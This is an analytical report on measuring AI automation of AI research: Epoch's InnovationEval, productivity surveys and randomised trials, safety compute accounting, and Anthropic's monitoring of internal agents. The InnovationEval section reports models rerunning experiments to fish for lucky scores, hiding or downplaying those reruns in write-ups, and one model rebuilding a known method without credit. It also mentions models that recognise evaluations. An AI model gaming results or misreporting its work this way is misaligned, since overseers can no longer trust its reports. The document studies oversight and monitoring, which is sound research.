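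*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results of Epoch AI's InnovationEval. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours on an AI chip, without internet access, to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Success was measured numerically against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

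Neither came close to matching SDPO's gains. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gains on a generous reading, apparently because Sol copied earlier methods it had access to. The method also made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye compared results after similar amounts of training time, the figure fell to 15%.

Newer models had probably been trained on the SDPO paper, but they didn't match SDPO either. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it in the write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several poor results. Owen and Bye infer that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as well as having them. This is somewhat at odds with Kirgis and colleagues' finding that agents could do all the engineering, but running the experiments is easier than getting a delicate training method to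 work.

The comparison is also harsher than it looks, because SDPO is a human success that Epoch picked after the fact, and most human attempts to invent a training method fail too. A fairer baseline would be what a typical researcher achieves with the same chips and starting point. Owen and Bye plan to expand and repeat the test, and they think recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

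Their results are consistent with Anthropic's 26%, because a person supervises work at AL4 but not in InnovationEval. They also bear on how much effort that supervision takes. Both models reran nearly identical experiments and benefited from the luckiest results. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 points above the true value, so a useless method can look like a modest advance. The models' written reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out, so a supervisor who read only the write-ups could have approved both methods.

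## Surveys and controlled experiments on productivity

Work records can show how much of a lab's research AI does, but not how long the same people would have taken without it. Researchers can estimate that by surveying staff or by running an experiment. Staff surveys have produced the largest productivity figures in the debate, up to about 12x in October 2026. In an experiment, researchers disallow AI on randomly chosen tasks and compare how long the work takes with and without it. When METR did this in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI was making them faster, but on average it slowed them down.

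### Why people misjudge their own uplift

To estimate their uplift from AI, people have to compare the work they did with what they would have done without it, which they can't observe. A programmer who builds a feature in a day with an agent can only guess how long it would have taken by hand. Guessing gets harder over time, because someone who has used agents for a year has few recent memories of working without them.

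New work that people do only because AI makes it easy inflates these estimates, just as it inflates AI's share of research. METR (2026), which surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of the working week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. The website alone would have taken 120 hours, so the output of a 40-hour week would have taken 156 hours, or 3.9 times as long. But if AI doesn't help with the other 36 hours, the academic has built a website and done slightly less research than before. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff answer productivity questions by thinking of the tasks they now do with AI, which would inflate their answers in the same way.

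People who answer may also differ from those who don't, since enthusiasts have more reason to fill in a survey about AI. Few people answering a quick poll in a chat channel will think through how a month without AI would go.

### METR's survey of technical workers

METR tried to avoid the website problem by asking about value, meaning whatever the respondent, their team or their leadership would find valuable. Respondents estimated this in three ways: how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. A separate question covered speed.

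The median answers were 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on the wording, and 3x for speed. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figure, but was surprised that the gap wasn't larger.

Answers to the three value questions were less consistent than METR had hoped. Someone who would have needed two months to do last month's work without AI should also say they would have produced half the value without it, but the answers to those two questions differed noticeably. The number of copies should have been higher than the number of months, because splitting work between people is inefficient, but it wasn't clearly higher. Respondents may have been turning a general impression into a number each time instead of working out an answer.

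METR also examined seven people who claimed at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect published work by two of them, and it is confident that both overstated their gains. METR's own employees gave lower answers than any other group. They knew about METR's earlier research on overestimates, and METR leans weakly towards thinking this made their answers more accurate. But that knowledge might instead have made them too cautious, or their work might suit AI less well.

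The sample is far from representative of frontier labs. More than a third of participants were academics and PhD students, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. Most participants were paid, $200 on average. The median participant would have given up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence of a large gain from AI, since employers, not staff, receive most of the value of faster work.

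### Anthropic's staff polls

In a March 2026 Slack poll, 130 Anthropic employees reported a median fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower and cites METR's research on overestimates. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, complained that Anthropic had published neither the question nor how long people spent on it. His impression was that employees who had thought about the subject in some detail would put the serial labour acceleration closer to 1.5x than 4x.

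The 4x estimate from Anthropic's staff is closer to the speed estimates in METR's survey than to the value estimates. Anthropic's staff may therefore have been thinking of speed, although they also had a stronger model than most of METR's respondents.

The figures from October are much higher. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR received these results during its assessment of Anthropic and treated them as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and individual gains don't add up to the same acceleration for the company.

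The rise from 4x to 12x is also less informative than it looks, because the March figure is a median and the October figure is a mean. If nine people answered 4x and one answered 84x, the median would be 4x and the mean 12x, so a few very high answers could account for the whole difference. The people who use the newest model may also be the ones who benefit most from it.

The doubling since Mythos 5 would still be informative if the same people had answered the same question each time and exaggerated equally, but no public record shows whether the wording or the respondents stayed the same. Taken literally, 12x also implies faster progress than METR found. Under Greenblatt's formula, a twelvefold serial acceleration would make AI progress almost three times as fast, while METR's central estimate for Anthropic was about twice the earlier rate.

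### The survey in Anthropic's February risk report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic also used a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the job of an entry-level researcher, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D was therefore very low. The argument rested mainly on this survey of 16 employees because Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests for autonomous work.

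METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's survey of 16 people provided little evidence about the level of risk. The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would have recorded a unanimous "unlikely", even though 40% is far too high to rule out the danger.

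The survey's wording may also have biased staff towards reassuring answers. Its title referred to ASL-4, a stricter tier in Anthropic's safety policy, and staff read in the opening lines that their answers would help decide whether the model belonged in that tier. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

Five of the 16 respondents initially gave a higher probability than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up with those who had given low answers. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and found no sign of strong pressure, but following up only with people who gave high answers can only lower the result.

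Anthropic then stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. It would have been accurate to say that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them after a follow-up, and one did not answer.

METR sent Anthropic two versions of the review on 27 April. The first addressed the risk report as it stood. The second omitted two criticisms because METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the tool improvements. Both versions criticized the sample size, the wording and the coarse answer options. METR recommended that the survey use neutral wording, include more respondents, and either offer an option for a chance below 1% or let respondents enter any percentage.

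METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of credible reports, months after release, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. Its deeper objection would apply even to a perfect survey. If AI did all the engineering and analysis while people chose the research direction, no researcher's job would be fully automated, but AI progress could still speed up enormously.

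### The 2025 trial

METR doubts these surveys largely because of an experiment it ran between February and June 2025. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract of the resulting paper by Joel Becker and colleagues. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

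Survey respondents have to imagine how long their work would have taken without AI, whereas researchers can measure the difference by randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without it. With enough tasks, the two groups should be about equally difficult, so any large difference in time comes from AI. In this experiment, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

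Becker and colleagues examined 20 features of the trial that might explain the slowdown, such as the projects' high quality standards and the developers' limited experience with AI tools. They couldn't entirely rule out that the trial's design had affected the result, but the slowdown persisted across their analyses.

The models in the trial are now far behind the frontier, so the slowdown it measured is mostly of historical interest. The gap between what developers believed and what the trial measured still matters for interpreting surveys. In METR's 2026 survey, the median respondent recalled a 1.3x uplift for March 2025. That is close to what the developers in the trial believed at about that time, even though the trial measured a slowdown. Agreement between surveys may therefore show only that people share the same impression.

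How much to correct later surveys for this error depends on how one describes it. The developers overestimated the time they saved by about 40 percentage points. An answer of 4x means that the work takes 75% less time, and subtracting 40 points leaves a 35% reduction, or about 1.5x. Another way to describe the error is that the developers thought they were working about 1.5 times as fast as they really were, and dividing 4x by 1.5 gives about 2.7x. Both corrections may fail for people with much better tools.

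### Why the follow-up trial broke down

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of whom had also taken part in the first. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, and for each task METR again decided at random whether they could use AI. The table shows the results as speeds, where anything above 1x means AI saved time.

| Developers | Change in time with AI (confidence interval) | Equivalent speed with AI |
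|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 (16) | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84x |
| Second trial, returning developers (10) | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22x |
| Second trial, new developers (47) | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04x |

Both confidence intervals in the second trial include zero effect. METR's main concern was that the trial was missing the developers and tasks that AI would help most. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer said, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed," and reported avoiding tasks that took two hours with AI and 20 without.

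Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts four of them to two hours each and doesn't help with the other six, so the total falls from 100 hours to 68. If the developer submits only those six, the trial will find no effect.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more of the people who disliked working without AI. Some participants were less likely to finish tasks when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others handed a task to an agent and worked on something else while they waited. If two tasks run side by side for three hours and the developer records three hours for each, the total comes to six hours, though only three passed.

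METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the one it measured, but calls the data very weak evidence of how much larger. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is more definite about the direction, and treats the data as a sign that recent models make developers materially faster. Developers' refusals to work without AI don't establish this on their own, because the developers of 2025 also believed that AI was saving them time. People may dislike working without AI because it is tedious, even if it is no slower.

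Researchers can instead use agents' logs to estimate how much time the agents save. In February, an exploratory analysis by METR (2026) of seven of its technical staff estimated time savings of a factor of 1.5 to 13 on tasks where they used Claude Code. METR treats this as a soft upper bound on their real productivity gain, because people choose to use agents where agents help most. Using logs avoids the problem of refusals, but someone still has to estimate how long the work would have taken without the agent.

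### Output in the field

Companies can also count what their staff produce. For this measure, whether more work gets finished matters more than who did it. Two studies from 2026 found that activity grew much faster than finished work or the capacity to check it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a company that demanded they double their output (a "2x mandate"). They eventually produced 2.09 times as many pull requests (proposed code changes, which colleagues normally review). The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold from early 2025, and AI wrote about 90% of them by the end. But the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load about doubled.

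The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that no person reviewed therefore roughly tripled, from 11% to 32%. The total number of pull requests also tripled, so if the starting points are comparable, the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. This could be an example of Chan and colleagues' oversight gap, unless the automated reviews were good enough to replace the missing human ones.

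Code quality did not obviously collapse. The number of changes that developers later reversed grew more slowly than the number of pull requests. But developers only reverse a change if they notice a fault, and they were checking a smaller share of the code. AI-written changes took 22% longer from start to finish than other changes by the same person in the same month. The researchers adjusted for the size of each change, but they warn that AI may have received harder work in ways their data doesn't record.

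Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied software releases as well as coding activity. According to *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026), they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as it did without AI. The extra coding may have improved the releases, but in that case downloads might have been expected to rise more.

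Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per engineer implies an uplift of more than 2x from coding agents alone under every standard economic model he tried. He reasons that even if code contributes to research with strongly diminishing returns, an eightfold increase would still raise research output substantially. For example, if research output were proportional to the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code would double it.

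Kwa assumes that new lines of code are as good and as concise as old ones, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. If much of the new code never reaches a release, like some of the activity in the MIT Sloan example, the effective increase is much smaller than eightfold. If the amount of useful code were two and a half times what it was before, the cube-root rule would give an uplift of only about 1.36x. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

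### What a trial inside a lab would involve

As of the end of November 2026, no frontier lab appears to have published a randomised trial of AI's effect on its own researchers. A lab could avoid some of METR's difficulties because its participants would be employees rather than volunteers who can turn down the study.

METR suggests assigning people, instead of tasks, to work with or without AI, so that participants can't hold back the tasks AI is best at. Inside a lab, assigning whole teams would make more sense, since a researcher without an agent could ask a colleague who has one. Each team would need the same compute for experiments, or the trial would partly measure access to compute. Researchers from elsewhere in the company could rate the results without knowing which teams had used AI.

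Such a trial could be useful even if it were fairly imprecise. If the value of a team's work over a month varies with a standard deviation of 40%, and a lab assigns 20 teams to each group, the trial would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 35%. It would miss small improvements between models, but it could easily distinguish Greenblatt's 1.55x from the 4x in the March poll.

The more AI raises productivity, the more output the lab would lose by running the experiment. If AI makes every team 1.55 times as productive, taking it away from half of them for a month would lose the lab about 18% of that month's output. If AI makes them 4 times as productive, the loss would be 37.5%. METR notes that trials become more expensive as models improve, because working without AI takes increasing extra effort. The lab would lose much less output if it instead gave a new model to half of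 the teams a month early. This would measure only the gain over the previous model, but repeating it with each model would show whether the gains were growing.

Secrecy may be another obstacle. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained the cuts to METR's November report by saying that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, The Indian Express reports. Publishing a single uplift figure would disclose much less than those details, and Anthropic already publishes figures from its polls. The loss of output is probably the bigger deterrent, though no lab seems to have given its reasons.

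Labs could also improve their surveys with little effort. METR recommends asking about value, and thinks managers or people who study productivity might give better answers than the staff using the tools. It would also like to ask people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI for a month, and then actually take it away from some of them, so that they have a reason to answer carefully. Greenblatt would prefer that an outside organisation run the survey, and that it question employees who understand the different definitions of uplift rather than a representative sample. Choosing such employees should reduce confusion about the question, but people who follow AI forecasting closely may also share its assumptions.

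## Compute accounts: how much goes to safety

Labour and compute are the main inputs to research. Compute is easier to measure than what AI adds to researchers' labour, because a lab's systems can record which jobs run on which chips and for how long. A lab that also knows what each job was for can calculate how much of its compute goes to safety. Anthropic did this for one week in July 2026 and reported that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI R&D. That figure depends on what the total includes and on how Anthropic classified work that makes a model both safer and more capable.

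### Where a lab's compute goes

A lab uses its chips to serve customers, to do the final training runs for the models it releases, and to run experiments, many of which test ideas that never reach a product. Its own staff and agents also use finished models. Safety work is spread across these activities. A safety team might train a small model to see whether a technique makes it more honest, or run a finished model thousands of times to look for deception, and these jobs use the chips in much the same way as other teams' jobs do.

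Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments. It concluded in March 2026, drawing on new evidence from the stock-market listings of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, that final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending. An outsider who estimates the compute used to train a released model therefore misses most of the compute used for research, including nearly all of the compute used for safety research.

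Anthropic's IPO prospectus makes it possible to estimate roughly how one frontier lab divides its compute. The table shows the estimates from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, with percentages of total compute spending.

| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
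| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

If 6% of R&D compute goes to safety and R&D uses 66% of the lab's total compute, about 4% of the total goes to safety. At that rate, Anthropic would have spent about $360 million on safety compute in the first half of 2026. Both results are rough, because they apply one week's share to six months of spending, and "internal use" may include work unrelated to R&D. The draft prospectus gives no figure for safety research spending, according to The Indian Express's *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

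*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a standard format for compute accounts and illustrates it with an invented lab. The lab uses 64% of its compute for capabilities R&D, 4% for other R&D, 4% for classifiers that check customers' requests for misuse, and 21% for serving customers, and leaves 7% idle. If all the other R&D is safety research, the lab could truthfully report its safety share as 4% of all compute, 6% of R&D compute, or 8% of all compute with the misuse classifiers included.

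When the total is R&D compute, safety's share can also rise without any increase in safety research. Suppose the invented lab cut capabilities R&D from 64% of its compute to 20% and used the freed chips to serve customers. Safety would rise from 6% of R&D compute to 17% with the same number of chips. The cut may itself be good for safety, because the lab would be advancing its models with far less compute.

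### Anthropic's figures for July

Anthropic's sample ran from 13 to 20 July. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and evaluations as examples of what the company counted as safety.

Press accounts disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Soni, reporting for Reuters, gives it as the safety share of the compute used for research carried out by AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives it as the share of R&D compute that went to AI-driven research, whatever its purpose. Soni's reading is much better supported. Mint, Business Today and The Indian Express report the figure as Soni does, and Infobae writes explicitly that 12% of the compute directed by AI agents in R&D went to safety projects. Only EconoTimes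 gives the other reading, and it published more than five weeks after Anthropic's post.

Ghaffary, at Bloomberg, was imprecise in a different way, writing that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". This replaces R&D compute with all compute, and a broad category of safety research with the narrower job of watching models for bad behaviour.

On Soni's reading, the two percentages imply that AI-driven research used less than about half of R&D compute. If it had used half, the 12% of that half devoted to safety would equal the full 6% of R&D compute that went to safety, leaving none for safety research led by people. If it used 40%, the safety share of the remaining 60% would be 2%.

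Large training runs use a great deal of compute for capabilities. If Anthropic counts them as led by people, they would lower the safety share of human-led research, so the higher share in AI-driven research doesn't necessarily mean that agents favour safety. Anthropic also points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models.

A single week may not be typical either, because large training runs start and stop. Suppose a lab always gives safety a tenth of the chips that its large training runs leave free. The safety share is 4% in a week when those runs occupy 60% of its research chips and 10% in a week without them, even though the lab's priorities are the same. As far as the public knows, Anthropic chose which week to report after that week had passed, so an average over a quarter would be more informative. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two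 weeks that covers the whole period.

### How to count mixed work

Some research makes a model both safer and more capable. For example, training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it less likely to do something nobody asked for and also a better product. When work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, which is why it describes its figures as conservative.

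The rule for counting mixed work can change a lab's measured safety share several-fold. Suppose a lab uses 6 units of compute for pure safety work, 20 for mixed work and 74 for pure capability work. Its safety share is 6% if all the mixed work counts as capability and 26% if it all counts as safety.

Anthropic's rule falls between these extremes because it settles how to count compute that benefits safety and capability equally, but leaves open how to judge which benefit is larger. Suppose 8 of the 20 mixed units mainly serve safety, 8 mainly serve capability, and 4 serve both equally.

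| What counts as safety | Safety share |
|---|---|
| Only work with no capability benefit | 6% |
| Work that serves safety more than capability | 14% |
| Work that serves safety at least as much as capability | 18% |
| Any work with a safety benefit | 26% |

The second row is the natural reading of Anthropic's rule. It is conservative about ties, but a lab that applied it would still have to weigh the safety benefit of every mixed project against the capability benefit. Its staff might sincerely overestimate the safety benefit of their own work. If they counted the 8 units that mainly serve capability as safety, the share would rise from 14% to 22%.

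Dean and Larsen avoid that judgement by counting all work with any positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to count too much rather than too little. They want a definition that would let governments or labs slow AI progress by restricting capabilities compute, so wrongly leaving out work that speeds up progress is much worse for their purpose than wrongly including work that doesn't. They note that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would be a simple way to meet all their requirements, but they reject this definition because it would also restrict safety research and outside access to models.

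A strict rule is less suitable for measuring safety effort. In the example, it would leave out three quarters of the compute with some safety benefit. A lab that had to reach a minimum share under such a rule would have a reason to move compute from useful mixed projects to pure safety projects, even less useful ones. A lab could avoid this problem by publishing separate totals for pure safety, mixed and pure capabilities work, so that readers could apply whichever rule suits their purpose.

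### Shares and amounts over time

A lab's safety compute can grow quickly while its share of total R&D compute falls. If safety compute doubles from 6 units to 12 but the total triples from 100 to 300, the safety share drops from 6% to 4%. Someone who cares about how much safety research gets done would see an improvement, while someone worried that safety is falling behind capabilities would see a decline.

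Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. If it had quadrupled its safety compute, the safety share would still have fallen by about a fifth. Labs may have room to keep growing this fast for a while. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced labs together probably used less than half. A lab can therefore add chips much faster than the world does, and its safety team's compute would need to grow at the same rate to keep its share.

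For these reasons, a lab would ideally publish the amount of safety compute as well as the share. The amount is more commercially sensitive because, together with the share, it reveals the size of the lab's whole research programme. An index of the amount, with the first period set to 100, would show growth without revealing that size.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

The best-known promise of this kind came in July 2023, when OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years. The wording matters because the 20% did not apply to compute OpenAI secured later.

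The phrase "secured to date" tied the promise to the compute OpenAI had in 2023, so the team was not promised a share of any compute added later. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units a year, of which the team would get 20. If OpenAI's compute then tripled every year, it could keep its promise while the team's share fell to less than 7% after one year and about 2% after two. The wording also left unclear whether the team would get 20% every year or an equivalent amount spread over all four years.

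OpenAI does not appear to have delivered even the smaller amount. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Later that month, Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* reported that the team had never come close to its 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Fortune relied on unnamed people familiar with the team, and OpenAI had published no compute accounts that could confirm or refute their claims. Safety researchers elsewhere in the company also used compute that the pledge may not have covered, so the team's allocation isn't a measure of OpenAI's total safety share.

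### Proposals for a minimum

In October 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. Their proposal covers a broader category of work than Anthropic's measure and counts money instead of compute, so a lab at 6% by Anthropic's measure isn't necessarily 27 points short. But the lab is probably well below a third unless Anthropic's definition leaves out a great deal of work.

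AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends a minimum for safety compute and auditors with extensive access inside the companies. The auditors would check that the lab published all code and outputs from the reserved compute, with limited exceptions, so they would not have to decide what counts as safety. Publication would let outsiders spot gross abuses. It would also give a lab little reason to use the compute for secret improvements to its models, since its competitors could read the results.

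Publishing capability research removes the lab's private advantage, but it doesn't prevent the research. If a lab used its reserved compute to discover a better training method and published it, every competitor could use it and the field might speed up. Some valuable safety work is also dangerous to publish, such as tests of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. Exceptions to publication would need to cover that work without letting labs hide ordinary capability research.

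Under the same proposal, the government would measure how capable frontier models are and adjust the minimum accordingly. IFP's plan for thresholds on automated R&D is also conditional, but it gives labs more choice. They could move their compute and talent either into making automated research safer and society more resilient, or into serving customers and developing new applications.

A minimum share for safety and a cap on capabilities can have very different effects on pace. If at least 20% of R&D compute must go to safety, a lab can still spend up to 80% on capabilities, and if its total compute doubles, its capabilities compute can double too. A cap limits capabilities work directly and lets the lab use the remaining compute for customers. In Dean and Larsen's illustration of a paced lab, capabilities R&D takes 20% of all compute and serving customers takes 51%.

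Moving compute to customers might cost a lab less than it appears. Anthropic's prospectus describes customer demand that exceeds its compute, and Tom's Hardware puts the company's first-half revenue at $16.3 billion, almost seven times what it spent on serving customers. Additional chips would probably earn less than the average, since labs tend to serve the most valuable customers first. The longer-term cost would also be higher if competitors kept improving their models, because Anthropic depends on new releases to drive usage and revenue.

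According to EconoTimes, Anthropic discusses in its post reserving resources for safety and limiting the share available to AI research agents. The company says it would expect its numbers to change if labs coordinated on pacing. It has not set a minimum or a target for the share of compute it spends on safety.

### Compute, staff and money

A low compute share may understate safety effort because some safety research depends more on people than on compute. For example, a researcher working out how to test whether a model is lying may think for weeks and then run one small experiment, while a colleague comparing training methods may use thousands of chips every day. Business Today reports that Anthropic makes this point about its own figures.

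Staff shares would capture more of that work. Suppose 15% of a lab's researchers work on safety and use 6% of its R&D compute. On average, each of them uses about a third as much compute as a colleague in capabilities. That ratio is a problem if safety researchers have promising experiments that they can't run. A log of refused or delayed compute requests, broken down by team, would help show whether they do, and would have helped in judging the complaints from OpenAI's team.

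Headcount is also a flawed measure, since it gives a new graduate the same weight as a research leader and many people divide their time between safety and capabilities. A lab could also raise its reported safety share by renaming a team. Chan and colleagues include headcount and compute use among the metrics that outsiders could start estimating from public sources, but job titles on public profiles would show little about how people divide their time.

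A budget share combines pay and compute, but at a frontier lab it mostly reflects compute, which Epoch AI finds accounts for the majority of AI companies' expenses. Suppose the lab in the example spends $1 on research staff for every $6 on research compute, and pays its safety researchers the same as its other researchers. Safety then takes 7.3% of the research budget, much closer to its 6% share of compute than to its 15% share of staff. If every researcher moved to safety and the compute stayed where it was, safety's share of the budget would reach only 19%. To spend a third of its research budget on safety with 15% of its staff working on it, the lab would have to give safety about 36% of its compute.

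As agents take over research tasks such as designing safety tests and reading through models' reasoning, work that would have appeared in the accounts as salary appears as compute instead. If this continues, compute figures will reflect a larger share of the total effort. The 12% for AI-driven research may then become a better guide to safety effort than the 6%, because it excludes at least some of the large jobs that people start.

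Safety's share of compute, like any input measure, does not show whether the research works. A lab might report a high share but get little for it because its models have learned to recognise the evaluations it spends heavily on. If a lab found a way to run its usual safety tests on half the chips, its reported share could fall despite the improvement. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes the returns on its safety investments as unclear. A compute share is more useful for checking whether a lab backs its stated priorities with resources, particularly since the prospectus also acknowledges that safety competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers.

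### Relabelling and the case for logs

Once a safety share affects a lab's reputation or legal obligations, the lab has a reason to describe capability work as safety work. This need not involve lying. A team building a model that finds errors in code could call it an oversight tool, a coding product or training data for the next model, and all three might be accurate. Westover and Sheffield therefore require a definition that still works when companies change or reframe their activities to avoid the capabilities label. They also largely ignore work that uses little compute, which leaves fewer borderline cases to decide.

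Compute has an advantage over surveys and job titles because a relabelled computing job still leaves a record of the chips it used, the code it ran and the data it processed. Dean and Larsen want companies to log every R&D job's owner, time, chip type, chip-hours, code and datasets, with links to the agent that started it and any jobs it started in turn. AI and human reviewers would then classify the jobs. An auditor could compare the total chip-hours logged with the chips the company owns or rents, and follow a supposed safety project to see whether its results went into the next model.

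The total requires a common unit because labs use several types of chip. Anthropic, for example, runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. If safety work gets 10% of a lab's chip-hours, all on older chips that do a third as much computation per hour as the rest, it gets 3.6% of the lab's computation. Dean and Larsen propose that companies convert all chip-hours to a single unit, such as the equivalent hours on an Nvidia H100, and publish the conversion rates.

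They also want each disclosure to describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company did not count as capability work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If capability work made up 10% of the compute in that category, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If it made up 2%, the chance would be 45%. Readers would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from its description.

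Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown when companies have strong incentives to cheat, but argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a lab's compute, the method could confirm a cut in capabilities R&D from 66% of compute to 20%. It couldn't verify a safety share as small as Anthropic's, which appears to be roughly 4% of all compute, because the possible error would be larger than the share itself.

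## Monitoring records of AI agents inside a lab

Logs of computing jobs can show how much work agents do and what it is for, but not whether anyone checked it. Anthropic therefore publishes figures on how it supervises its agents along with figures on automation and compute. If agents' work grows faster than people's ability to check it, the oversight gap (the oversight AI R&D needs minus the oversight it gets) widens even if the agents behave no worse.

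Agents start other agents, so the amount to check can grow very quickly. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes agents that each delegate dozens of tasks to sub-agents, so one request can set off more activity than the person who made it can follow. Each decision may also matter more. Chan and colleagues point out that when progress is fast, a single decision to develop the next model could bring a much larger jump in ability than it would today. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Anthropic finds that individual agents rarely misbehave but warns that the consequences of a decision could grow with automation.

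### Anthropic's figures for August

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An online monitor screened every action before the agent carried it out, usually within seconds, and could block it. A separate offline monitor later analysed transcripts of what the agents had done. Mint reports that Anthropic designed the monitoring to catch both immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually across several agents.

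| Measure | Anthropic's figure | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions screened | More than 1 billion in August | On average, at least one every 80 seconds per running agent |
| Decisions blocked | About 1 in 47,000 | At least 21,000 in the month, or nearly 700 a day |
| Transcripts flagged afterwards | About 100,000 a week | About 440,000 in the month |
| Cases passed to people | About 50 a week | One for every 2,000 flagged transcripts |

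People could not do this screening. At ten seconds per decision, a billion decisions would take 2.8 million hours, or a month's work for about 17,000 full-time reviewers. Even among the transcripts the offline monitor flags, a person sees only about one in 2,000, and further automated review handles the rest. That share may be somewhat higher if one case can include several related transcripts.

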